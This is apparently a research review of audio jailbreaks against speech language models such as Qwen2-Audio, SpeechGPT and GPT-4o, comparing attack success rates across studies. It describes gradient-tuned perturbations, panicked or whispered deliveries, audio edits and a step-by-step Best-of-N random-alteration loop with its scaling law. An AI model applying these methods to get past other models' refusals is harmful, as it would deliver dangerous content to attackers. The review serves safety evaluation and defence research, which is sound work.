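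Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, attacked models that others had built and released in 2024. They mainly wanted to test a way of repairing a model's internal activity during an attack, so they first needed a strong attack. They used projected gradient descent on 246 harmful questions in three synthetic voices, and the attack succeeded on average 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni. Clean speech, typed questions and speech with random noise all scored 0%. Success on Qwen2-Audio ranged from 76% to 82% depending on the voice.

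### One sound for many requests

Gupta and colleagues looked for a single sound that would work with any request, so that an attacker wouldn't have to compute a new perturbation for every recording. They tuned short audio clips to make SALMONN, an open speech model, more likely to produce a set of 66 hateful sentences, with no question attached. They then combined each clip with typed requests that the model normally refused. The best clips succeeded up to 65% of the time on the kind of hateful request they were tuned for, and also worked on some requests about other topics, such as illegal activity. The researchers also tuned a one-second burst of noise on several recordings at once. It succeeded 40% of the time by itself and 28% of the time on average when played before a recording that they had left out of the tuning.

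Gupta and colleagues also ran the clips through the speech recogniser inside SALMONN. One clip began as a child asking, "What is the highest mountain in the world?" After 500 rounds of tuning, the recogniser transcribed it as "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." Transcripts of other clips turned into first-person speech from someone full of hatred. The perturbations had added words that people couldn't make out, and success tended to peak when those words were nastiest. This partly supports the rival view that the attacks succeed because of the words, since the attacker was using the continuous signal to deliver them.

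However, the attack didn't depend on hidden words. With stricter limits on the perturbation, the transcripts stayed correct and the clips still had success rates of 7% to 40%. The results also don't fit the first-order formula well. It predicts that halving *e* halves the effect, but Gupta and colleagues found no link between how strict the limit was and how often the attack worked. For two of their three ways of hiding the sound, the strictest limit gave the strongest attack. They started from only five recordings, so some of this could be chance.

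Untuned random noise succeeded 8% of the time on SALMONN. In separate tests by Peri and colleagues, adding noise made SpeechGPT, an open model, give harmful answers to 20% to 22% of the questions it had previously answered safely. So *SPIRIT*'s finding that noise has no effect doesn't hold for every model. Where noise does work, the model's refusals were probably weak already, and an attacker has little need to tune the audio with gradients.

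### Models that turn sound into tokens

SpeechGPT presents a different obstacle because it replaces each short stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a codebook. A slight change to the waveform usually doesn't alter which entry is nearest, so the output stays the same and the gradient carries no information. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) call this gradient shattering.

The researchers overcame the problem by splitting it in two. They first searched for a sequence of audio tokens that made the wanted response likely, then adjusted the waveform until each stretch of sound matched its chosen token more closely than any other. Choosing the wanted response was also difficult, because models start their answers in different ways. SpeechGPT often repeats the question, while Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly. So the researchers asked each model a harmless version of the request and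 copied the form of its reply. They placed the perturbation after the spoken request and shaped it to sound like a car horn or a barking dog.

Kang and colleagues tested tuned audio on the 520 requests in AdvBench. It raised the success rate from 5% with plain speech to 60% on SpeechGPT, and from 1.5% to 88% on Qwen2-Audio. They also had a synthetic voice read out text jailbreaks tuned on the underlying language models. On Qwen2-Audio, GCG's strings of near-random text succeeded 7% of the time and AutoDAN's readable prompts 72%. They didn't try the same prompts typed, so these results don't settle whether sound is easier to tune than text. They also report near-perfect success on the speech version of GPT-4o (a 2024 model), but in that test a language model reworded the requests and a synthetic voice read them out, so the result isn't evidence about tuned waveforms.

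In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked SpeechGPT without using gradients. They added random audio tokens to a harmful request, then tried replacements for each added token in turn and kept the one with the lowest loss. They then converted the tokens into sound and adjusted it until SpeechGPT's tokeniser recovered the same tokens. The success rate averaged 89% across six categories of harmful question, compared with 23% for plain speech. The test was small, with ten questions per category, and was scored mostly by hand.

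This result counts against the view that continuity is the problem, because the attack searched a list of discrete symbols, much like a search over words, and worked very well. SpeechGPT may never have learned to refuse when a request ends in strange sounds, in which case the weakness is in its safety training.

Tokenisers may also be easier to avoid than these attacks suggest. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, worked with the continuous values that an audio codec computes just before it rounds them to codebook entries. They trained a network to produce a perturbation in a single pass of less than 7 milliseconds. They attacked sound classifiers and speaker-verification systems, which do not refuse requests, so the result shows how fast an attacker could work but not that a speech model would comply.

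### Taking a perturbation apart

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (October 2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues examined which frequencies a perturbation depends on. They attacked Qwen2-Audio with all 520 AdvBench requests, using a variant of AdvWave that spreads the perturbation over the whole recording. The success rate, as scored by a judge model, rose from 0.8% with clean speech to 76.7%. One researcher labelled a sample of answers by hand without knowing which condition they came from. These labels suggested that the judge model had missed some harmful answers and that the true figure for the attack was about 87%.

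Several teams have now tuned audio against the same open models:

| Model | Source | Success with plain speech | Success with tuned audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Kang and colleagues | 1.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Djanibekov and colleagues | 0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Chen and colleagues | 0.8% | 76.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Kang and colleagues | 52.3% | 75.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Djanibekov and colleagues | 0% | 91.7% |
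| LLaMA-Omni | Chen and colleagues | 41% | 61% |
| SpeechGPT | Kang and colleagues | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| SpeechGPT | Ma and colleagues | 23% | 89% |

The results for Qwen2-Audio agree well, but those for LLaMA-Omni don't, possibly because the teams scored answers differently. Djanibekov and colleagues counted how often the model gave the attack's target response, which was only an agreement to help. They might not have counted a harmful answer that began differently. The other two teams had a judge assess the whole answer, and found that LLaMA-Omni often complied without any attack. The rise from 0% to 92% therefore probably overstates how much tuning added on that model.

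Chen and colleagues then divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time, leaving the speech untouched. Removing the top band cut the success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%. That band held a large share of the perturbation's energy, and energy alone predicted almost the whole ranking of the bands, so the drop doesn't show that the attack depends mainly on high frequencies. When the researchers redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one of them cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%. Keeping only one band cut it to almost zero. In a smaller test on 50 requests, the success rate was 28% with seven of the eight bands and 80% with all eight.

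Making the whole perturbation quieter lowered the success rate far less than removing one of its eight bands. Chen and colleagues turned it down by 4% to 13%, removing as much energy as each band had held, and the success rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The bands therefore seem to depend on one another, which the first-order formula leaves out. If their effects simply added up, removing one band would reduce the total effect by an eighth on average, about as much as the largest reduction in volume. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a band changes the waveform several times as much as turning down the volume.

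In a pilot with 20 requests, the researchers also computed new perturbations that could use only part of the spectrum. Those confined to one or two bands had success rates of 0%, 25% and 40%, while those confined to a random half of the spectrum's time and frequency cells averaged 86%. A finished perturbation is fragile, but an attacker who knows which half can't be used can often compute another that works. One would expect this if the signal has far more adjustable numbers than an attack needs.

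### Does continuity explain what audio adds?

Nearly all these speech models discard much of the waveform before the language model receives anything, so an attacker has fewer useful choices than the figure of 80,000 numbers implies. A log-mel spectrogram of five seconds of audio has about 64,000 values and leaves out the exact alignment of the sound waves, and the encoder condenses it further. The preprocessing does not prevent the attack, because the gradient passes through it and the attacker can use that gradient to find changes that survive.

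Tokenisation is a more serious obstacle because it blocks the gradient. *AdvWave* got around this, but it worked better on the two models that take in continuous features than on SpeechGPT, which takes in tokens. SpeechGPT was also trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to tokenisation alone.

Images are continuous too. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 adjustable numbers, nearly twice as many as five seconds of speech. Gupta and colleagues adapted their method from an attack on images and got similar success rates, though on a different set of requests. They also cite work in which tuned images jailbroke language models that text attacks had failed to break. Continuity may therefore explain why a model becomes easier to attack when its developers add a continuous input, but it gives no reason to think that audio is more vulnerable than images.

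Almost all this evidence also depends on access to the model's weights, or at least its loss values. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports jailbreaking the audio version of GPT-4o, using sounds designed to survive playback through a loudspeaker. But Peri and colleagues found that perturbations rarely carried over even between similar models. The targets are also old by the standards of late 2026. Even the October audit used Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters. It also allowed changes ten times as large as those Gupta and colleagues found inaudible.

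## The view that safety training does not cover how speech sounds

According to a third explanation, an attacker may get an answer to a refused request by repeating the same words in a panicked or hurried voice. This requires neither access to the model's internals nor a tuned waveform.

Open speech models mostly inherit their refusals from text, while their audio encoders learn from a wide variety of speech. A model can therefore understand a whispered request even if its safety training never included one. Foo and Lee showed that refusals carry over from text to plainly read requests. If this view is right, refusals should become less reliable as speech moves away from plain reading.

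### One request, six deliveries

To test this view, researchers have to change only the delivery of a request. Qian and Li (2026) came closest to doing so in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (prosody is the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech). They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, and used a commercial text-to-speech system to speak each one in six ways. They dropped five requests, three of them because a transcript of the audio got at least 5% of the words wrong. They also set every recording to the same loudness, so the whispers were no quieter than the rest. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges rated it harmful and it had more than 50 tokens of substantive content.

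These are the results for Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model, with one try per delivery:

| Delivery | Harmful answers, out of 95 requests |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panic | 38 |
| Anger | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 |
| Whisper | 28 |
| At least one of the six | 44 |

Typed requests also succeeded 4 times. The commanding delivery is a weaker test than the others because the researchers switched to a male voice when the female voice used elsewhere couldn't go low enough. The other five deliveries still succeeded on 40 requests.

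Qian and Li also tried emotional wording, adding urgency, anger or authority to the text and having a flat voice read it. This succeeded on 11 requests. They compare this with 44 for emotional audio with neutral wording, but 44 matches the total for all six tries, so the comparison may favour the audio. Panic alone is a safer comparison, and it succeeded on 38 requests in a single try. Combining emotional wording with emotional audio succeeded on 48, which wasn't significantly more than 44.

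The deliveries mostly succeeded on the same requests. If they had worked independently, at least one of the six would have succeeded on about 84 requests, but the total was 44, only six more than panic achieved by itself. Yet the deliveries sound very different. The fast voice spoke 235 words a minute and the whisper 120, and panic raised the pitch while the commanding voice lowered it. This suggests that Qwen2-Audio refuses some requests only weakly, and that many departures from plain reading are enough to get them answered. Qian and Li mention another possibility, that the model treats a distressed voice as a crisis that needs immediate help. The attack did work best on requests about self-harm (10 of 15) and worst on hate speech (4 of 14), but a crisis doesn't explain well why fast speech works.

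The evidence on GPT-4o (also a 2024 model) is much weaker. The six deliveries together succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 2.1% for one try in a neutral voice. At 2.1% a try, six independent tries in the same neutral voice would succeed on about 12% of requests. Repeated tries with the same recording are rarely independent, so the real figure is probably lower than 12%, but the extra tries could still account for much of the gap. The comparison for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 21.2% against at most 3.4%, has the same problem.

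Qian and Li also ran a small test with human speakers. Three people, some with accents, each recorded the same 20 requests. They got harmful answers to 25 of 60 recordings when coached to sound panicked and to 19 of 60 when using a commanding tone. These rates are close to those for the synthetic voices, so the effect probably isn't an artefact of speech synthesis. But there is no matching figure for the same people speaking neutrally, so it is unclear how much their delivery contributed.

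### A larger test of emotion finds much less

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, ran a similar experiment with all 520 AdvBench requests. They kept the words and the speaker fixed and produced a neutral version of each request, plus five emotions at three strengths, for 8,320 recordings in total. At least three trained listeners had to agree on the emotion and its strength, or the researchers made the recording again. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives success rates for six of the ten models:

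| Model | Neutral | Angry | Fearful | Highest for any emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.8% (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% (sad) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.8% (disgusted) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 8.0% (angry) |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2% | 22.3% | 21.7% | 32.2% (happy) |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 81.0% (disgusted) |

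Angry speech got harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio 37% of the time in one experiment and 1% of the time in the other. The choice of requests and judges probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two teams' figures for neutral speech are only a few points apart. The teams used different text-to-speech systems, and Feng and colleagues added a typed instruction to respond to the speech. Qian and Li withheld their recordings and code to avoid helping attackers, so other researchers can't easily find the cause. The large effect may depend on something particular to Qian and Li's recordings.

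A few models did react strongly. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 3.5% of mildly angry requests and 16.9% of very angry ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that medium-strength emotion often poses the greatest risk, but it had the highest success rate for only five of the ten models. Some of the differences are also small. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 18 of 520 requests spoken with medium sadness and 13 spoken with strong sadness.

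### Age, gender and style

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the apparent speaker as well as the emotion, using 200 AdvBench requests and four open models and repeating each test five times. With the words unchanged, an emotional tone raised the success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average. The success rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones. The paper suggests that models are more vulnerable to lower-pitched voices. This is hard to reconcile with the prosody study, in which panic raised the pitch and worked best.

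Their full attack also rewrites the request in emotional language. A small neural network then chooses the emotion, age and gender for each request, based on what worked on others. They added these parts one at a time, allowing three tries per request:

| Attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| With emotional wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
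| With a random voice style as well | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| With a style chosen for the request | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

On average, the wording and the random voice style each added 7 to 8 points. On Qwen2-Audio, the random style added only 2 points, while choosing the style added another 13. Choosing a style also changes the wording, because each emotion has its own rewritten text, so the result in the last row can't be credited to sound alone. Styles chosen for Qwen2-Audio also worked on newer and closed models. They raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on the type of prompt, and also raised it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

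### Accents keep the words, translations do not

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested accented and translated requests on five open models. An accent changes only the sound of a request, but a translation also changes the text, so it can weaken a refusal for reasons unrelated to audio.

Accent alone made little difference. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average with synthetic voices trained on English from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria, compared with 2.0% for an American voice. When Roh and colleagues had voices built for other languages read the English text, the average was 11.4%, ranging from 2.8% for Chinese voices to 19.3% for Japanese ones. But a voice built for Japanese may pronounce English much less clearly than a Japanese person would. The researchers measured transcription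 errors for the six English accents but not for these voices, so the higher rate could reflect garbled speech.

For translations, they ran each request both typed and spoken. The rates below are averages over the five models:

| Language | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| French | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Spanish | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Italian | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Portuguese | 6.1% | 6.3% |
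| German | 3.9% | 12.3% |

Switching from English to Portuguese raised the typed rate by 3.8 points and the spoken rate by 4.3, so the text could account for nearly all of the spoken increase. Switching to German raised the typed rate by only 1.5 points but the spoken rate by 10.3. Poor comprehension of spoken German doesn't obviously explain this gap, because the models answered harmless spoken questions about as accurately in German (63%) as in Portuguese (62%), compared with 90% in English.

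### Editing the recording

An attacker can also edit an ordinary recording with audio software. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied 20 such edits to spoken versions of 4,700 harmful requests. The edits made the opening second louder, changed the speed or pitch, imitated celebrities' voices, or added background noise, laughter or screams.

The effects of the edits depended heavily on the model. For the more explicit half of the requests, attacks on SALMONN 7B succeeded 31% of the time without edits. This rate rose by 21 points when the opening was much louder and by 18 with screams, but fell by over 25 when the pitch climbed in steps. On Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits, including the screams, lowered the success rate. On GPT-4o, the rate was 0.7% without edits, and no edit raised it by more than 1.5 points, or about four requests in the smaller set of 262 that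 the researchers tested it on.

Most edits made Qwen2-Audio refuse more often, whereas one would expect them to weaken refusals if safety training covered only plain speech. An edit can also make a request harder to understand, which may hide any effect on refusal. The researchers then combined edits, trying 32 versions of each request and counting a success if any version worked. The success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o and from 13% to 49% for Qwen2-Audio. These increases compare 32 tries with one, so they reflect the number of tries as well as the changes in sound. The same is true of the figures for repeated random sampling.

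### Might the model just mishear?

Sceptics can object that a model which fails to refuse distorted speech may not have understood it. If the model answers a different question, the attack hasn't really succeeded. If it misses the one word that would have triggered a refusal and still gives a harmful answer, the attack works because the model misheard the request, and safety training on varied voices might not fix that.

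The best support for the objection comes from *AJailBench*, the benchmark in *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had synthetic voices read out 1,495 text jailbreaks, then searched for combinations of seven edits that made replies look less like refusals. They limited the edits so that listeners could still follow the speech. On all five models, refusals became rarer, but so did answers that broke safety policy. For GPT-4o, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 24% to 31%, while the share that broke policy fell from 35% to 25%. Replies also became less relevant to the request on every model, which would be expected if the models had misheard it. However, average scores on a separate scale of harmfulness rose slightly for four of the five models.

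Feng and colleagues found a similar split in SALMONN 7B. Compared with a neutral voice, an angry voice raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 83% to 91%, but cut the share of harmful replies from 34% to 22%. Counting refusals alone would have made anger look like a successful attack.

Reverberation gives a more direct comparison, because Roh and colleagues measured how badly each effect disrupted transcription. These are the figures for American English, with success rates averaged over the five models:

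| Effect | Words transcribed wrongly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated whisper | 9% | 2.2% |
| Echo | 9% | 2.5% |
| Guitar-like reverberation | 16% | 17.6% |
| Room reverberation | 38% | 27.7% |
| Railway reverberation | 48% | 28.4% |

Attacks generally worked better with effects that disrupted transcription more. Roh and colleagues say their judge model excludes unrelated answers, but they checked it by hand only on recordings with an echo, which are easy to transcribe. The judge could have made more mistakes on heavily distorted recordings. Mishearing doesn't fully explain the attacks' success, though. With the guitar-like reverberation, attacks in a Philippine accent succeeded about 31% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the American voice, although the transcriber got only slightly more words wrong (19%).

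The objection is weakest against the prosody study. Qian and Li removed requests that a recogniser transcribed badly, and counted an attack as successful only if the response contained substantive harmful content, which a model is unlikely to produce if it misunderstood the request. They acknowledge that smaller recognition errors may remain. Even if the models recognised every word, they may have either failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

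### Unequal protection for different speakers

If refusal depends on the voice, people who make the same request get different treatment, even when they aren't attempting an attack. Feng and colleagues point out that users could trigger unsafe answers by accident. For example, an upset person might ask about self-harm, the category in which the prosody study found the highest success rate. The gaps that Li and colleagues report would leave elderly people less protected than younger ones.

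Accents add little risk in clean recordings but may matter more in poor conditions. With the guitar-like reverberation, the Kenyan voice's jailbreak success rate rose from about 2% to 40%, more than twice the American voice's rate. The transcriber also got 62% of the Kenyan voice's words wrong, so a Kenyan speaker in an echoing room might get service that is both worse and less safe. But Roh and colleagues used only one synthetic voice per accent, so they can't separate the effect of the accent from that of the voice's quality.

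Making models more cautious about unusual speech, an obvious remedy, would disadvantage the same people. A safeguard that treats a shaky, hurried or strongly accented voice as suspicious will refuse more harmless requests from those who always talk that way. *ParaBridge* (2026), which trains speech models to take account of vocal cues such as emotion or a child's voice, warns that the method sometimes causes refusals of harmless audio and that others could use it to profile speakers. Qian and Li tried filters that count unusual prosody as one sign of danger, and these wrongly refused 2.0% to 2.8% of 500 harmless emotional recordings. They don't break this figure down by accent, age or gender, so the rate could be much higher for some groups.

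## Best-of-N sampling with altered pitch, speed and noise

In the editing experiments, trying many versions of a request raised the success rate far more than most single edits did. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that likewise relies on repetition. It sends randomly altered versions of a recording until one gets a harmful answer. *N* is the number of tries, or the query budget. The attacker only needs to send audio and read the replies, without choosing a tone of voice or computing a gradient.

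The researchers found the method while red-teaming speech models. They first changed one property of a recording at a time, such as its pitch, accent or background noise, which raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. They guessed that changing several properties at once might work better.

### The loop

Suppose a company has trained a model never to reveal how a certain film ends, and an attacker has a recording of someone asking for the ending. The attack then runs as follows:

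1. A program draws random amounts for six changes and applies them all to the recording. The changes are to its speed, pitch and volume, and to the level of background speech, noise and music.
2. The program sends the altered recording to the model.
3. A judge model reads the reply and decides whether it gives away the ending.
4. If it doesn't, the program goes back to the original recording and draws new amounts. It stops when a reply succeeds or the budget runs out.

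Each try is independent of the results of earlier ones, so the attack does not get better at choosing changes that work, unlike projected gradient descent, where every step builds on the last.

Even occasional mistakes by the judge are a serious problem here, because thousands of tries give it many chances to make one. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and ignored replies that were very short or mostly restated the request. They then read every reply that the judge had flagged. If they overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though the loop had stopped there and might have succeeded if it had continued. Incomplete answers counted as successes if they contained relevant harmful information.

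### Results on 2024 models and some later ones

For the audio experiment, people read 159 HarmBench requests aloud, and each request got up to 7,200 tries. The attack succeeded on 59% of the requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 87% with DiVA, an open speech model built on Llama 3. It also succeeded on 71% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime API, the developer service behind ChatGPT's voice mode at the time. All four models date from 2024.

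The researchers ran similar attacks with typed requests, using random capitals and scrambled letters, and with images of the text in varying fonts and colours. These are the success rates after 7,200 tries:

| Model | Typed | Image | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |

Speech was the weakest point of the two Gemini models but not of GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, since scrambling a word and raising the pitch of a voice can't be measured on a common scale. But it shows that random variation is a problem for language models in general, and that audio is one of several ways to introduce it.

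In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the audio attack on 12 models, using 246 requests in a synthetic voice and 600 tries per request. The attack succeeded on an average of 88.9% of requests across all 12 models, including 65.4% for a December 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model and 97.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without alterations to the audio, those two models gave harmful answers to 3.3% and 5.7% of requests.

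Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse over 600 tries than its predecessor did over 7,200, but I would not read much into the size of that gap.

Peng and colleagues relied on a judge model's scores. People checked only 180 of its verdicts across all the attacks in the benchmark and found three answers wrongly marked as harmful. That error rate is good for judging a single answer, but the chance of a false success grows with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a request with 600 tries has a 45% chance of at least one false success.

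For newer models, the available figures are for single tries. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of harmful requests in clean audio and 82.5% of typed English ones. These rates are encouraging for ordinary use, but a refusal rate for one try is weak evidence of whether any of thousands would succeed. In their comparison of ten open models, Feng and colleagues tested speech with a smaller limit of 20 tries and replaced any recording that a transcriber couldn't follow.

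### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of tries in a fairly regular way, which they described with a power law:

*−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b)*

The left side is 0 when every request succeeds, and it grows as the success rate falls. The constants *a* and *b* differ between models, and a larger *b* means the success rate rises faster with extra tries.

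The typed attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the formula closely. It succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000. The negative logarithms of these rates are 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in tries multiplies this value by about 0.53, which makes *b* about 0.28. If the pattern continued, 100,000 tries would lower the negative logarithm to 0.13, a success rate of about 88%.

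A developer could use such a curve to estimate the risk from an attacker who makes more tries. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the final success rates. For audio, the predictions for 7,200 tries were off by 2.5 percentage points on average. The average errors were 4.4 points for text and 6.3 for images, and the predictions tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

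The power law seems odd at first, because repeated tries at one request shouldn't produce it. If every request had a constant 0.1% chance of success per try, the attack would break 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, of requests within 7,200 tries. The observed rates are only 59% to 87%.

The attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 11% of typed requests after 100 tries and 48% after 7,200. A constant chance of success on each try could produce the 48%, but it would give only 0.9% after 100 tries. The requests must therefore differ widely in difficulty, with the attack breaking the easy ones early and taking much longer on the others. The audio tests also support this. When the researchers applied the same 480 random alterations to every request, requests that were hard to break on one Gemini model tended to be hard on the other, with a correlation of 0.58 for human voices.

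*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the original experiments to explain when a power law appears. For any single request, the chance that all tries fail shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. A power law appears only in the average across requests, and only if enough requests have a tiny chance of success. More exactly, the density of requests with success chance *p* per try must behave like *p^(b−1)* as *p* approaches zero. This also explains why the success rate on one version of Llama 3 rose faster than a power law allows. The attack broke every request on that model, so there was no group of very hard requests.

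Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. Biroli attacked small open text models with up to 10,000 tries per request, mostly by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt. The exponent, measured on the failure rate, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. A power law fitted to the first 100 tries gave poor predictions for 10,000. Biroli didn't test speech models, and the audio forecasts extrapolated only about sevenfold beyond the data, a range over which a slow drift in the exponent causes little error. Forecasts that extend much further deserve less trust, including the suggestion by Hughes and colleagues that the attack may eventually succeed on any request.

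Biroli also shows how much the curve depends on the judge. One judge model flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

### The altered sound or the repetition?

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same recording can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In principle, this randomness could explain all of Best-of-N's success, with the altered sound adding nothing.

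For comparison, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered recording 500 times at temperature 1. With alterations, the success rate after 500 tries was 3 times as high on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a smaller test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, they used the same set of alterations for every try. Success still rose with repetition, but much more slowly than when the alterations changed each time, so varying the alterations seems to matter more than the distortion itself.

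The *JALMBench* results support the same conclusion, because Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token. Repeating an identical recording should then produce nearly the same reply each time, though commercial services vary a little even at this setting. Apart from any errors by the judge, the rise from 5.7% to 97.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash must therefore come almost entirely from the altered audio.

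Repeating a request without changing it can still succeed often on some models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a text experiment that did this. The measured success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

Luck also plays a large part in which altered recordings succeed. Hughes and colleagues took the recordings that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash and sent each one another 200 times. The recordings drew a harmful answer 15% of the time on average, but the median was only about 2%, so a few worked fairly reliably while most rarely worked again. The average across text, images and audio was roughly 20%. This unreliability hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one harmful answer.

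The successful recordings were also fragile. The software that changes speed is slightly random, so applying the same alterations again produced a file that sounded identical but differed in over half its samples. This cut the average success rate on repeat attempts from 14.6% to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" cut it to 2.5%. This fragility resembles that of tuned perturbations, and it fits the view that a continuous signal gives attackers many slightly different inputs to try. It fits less well with the idea that safety training has missed a particular kind of delivery, since an attack exploiting such a gap should still work with a polite word added at either end.

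The researchers then looked for patterns among the winning alterations:

- **Other requests:** none of the 480 random alterations worked on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model.
- **Topic:** they found no link between the type of alteration and the subject of the request.
- **Prediction:** a statistical model that tried to tell winning recordings from losing ones scored at best 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
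- **Descriptions:** Gemini 1.5 Flash described winning recordings as more robotic and monotone, and losing ones as more varied and human.

The score of 0.68 is weak but better than chance, so some alterations probably help more than others, though an attacker would gain little from knowing which ones.

### Average-case and worst-case safety

Most safety tests measure the average case, meaning how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single request. Best-of-N comes closer to the worst case, in which an attacker needs only one harmful answer and keeps asking after refusals.

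The two standards can rank models differently. Here are two invented models:

| Chance of success per try | After 1 try | After 100 tries | After 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every request | 0.1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1% for half the requests, 0.01% for the rest | 0.5% | 32% | 76% |

The first model is safer than the second against casual users but less safe against persistent attackers. Biroli derives the general version of this result, in which a wider spread of difficulty makes a model more vulnerable when attackers have few tries and less vulnerable when they have many. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

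A developer therefore needs success rates at several budgets, but measuring them directly takes many samples. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model how the chance of success varies between requests and use 100 samples to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

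How realistic the worst case is depends on the attacker's resources. Peng and colleagues consider attacks with success rates above 60% impractical because they typically take at least 100 seconds per request. That seems too reassuring, since someone who wants dangerous instructions can surely wait two minutes. A stronger obstacle is that a company might block an account that sends thousands of near-identical recordings, which these experiments weren't designed to test. Hughes and colleagues also switched off an optional safety filter on Gemini, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

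### Audio attacks that failed

Before and after finding Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues tried to build a universal audio jailbreak, a single set of alterations that would work on most requests. They first tested combinations of the most promising values for each kind of change. The best combination worked on 5% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Next they added changes one at a time, keeping whichever helped most on a batch of 60 requests. The success rate rose on that batch, but on new requests it was mostly lower than with no alterations. They also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the alterations towards those that score best, but it showed no steady improvement.

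The researchers also tried two attacks that used sounds other than speech. The first used Morse code and failed only because the Gemini models couldn't reliably tell long beeps from short ones, so they didn't understand the message. It could work on newer models that distinguish the beeps better. The second played an explosion or gunfire alongside a typed question about whatever had made the noise, and the models refused to answer. Safety training on text apparently covered this case, though the test was small.

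These failures may explain why random sampling did so well. Step-by-step search relies on building up small improvements, but slightly changing a successful recording usually made it less effective.

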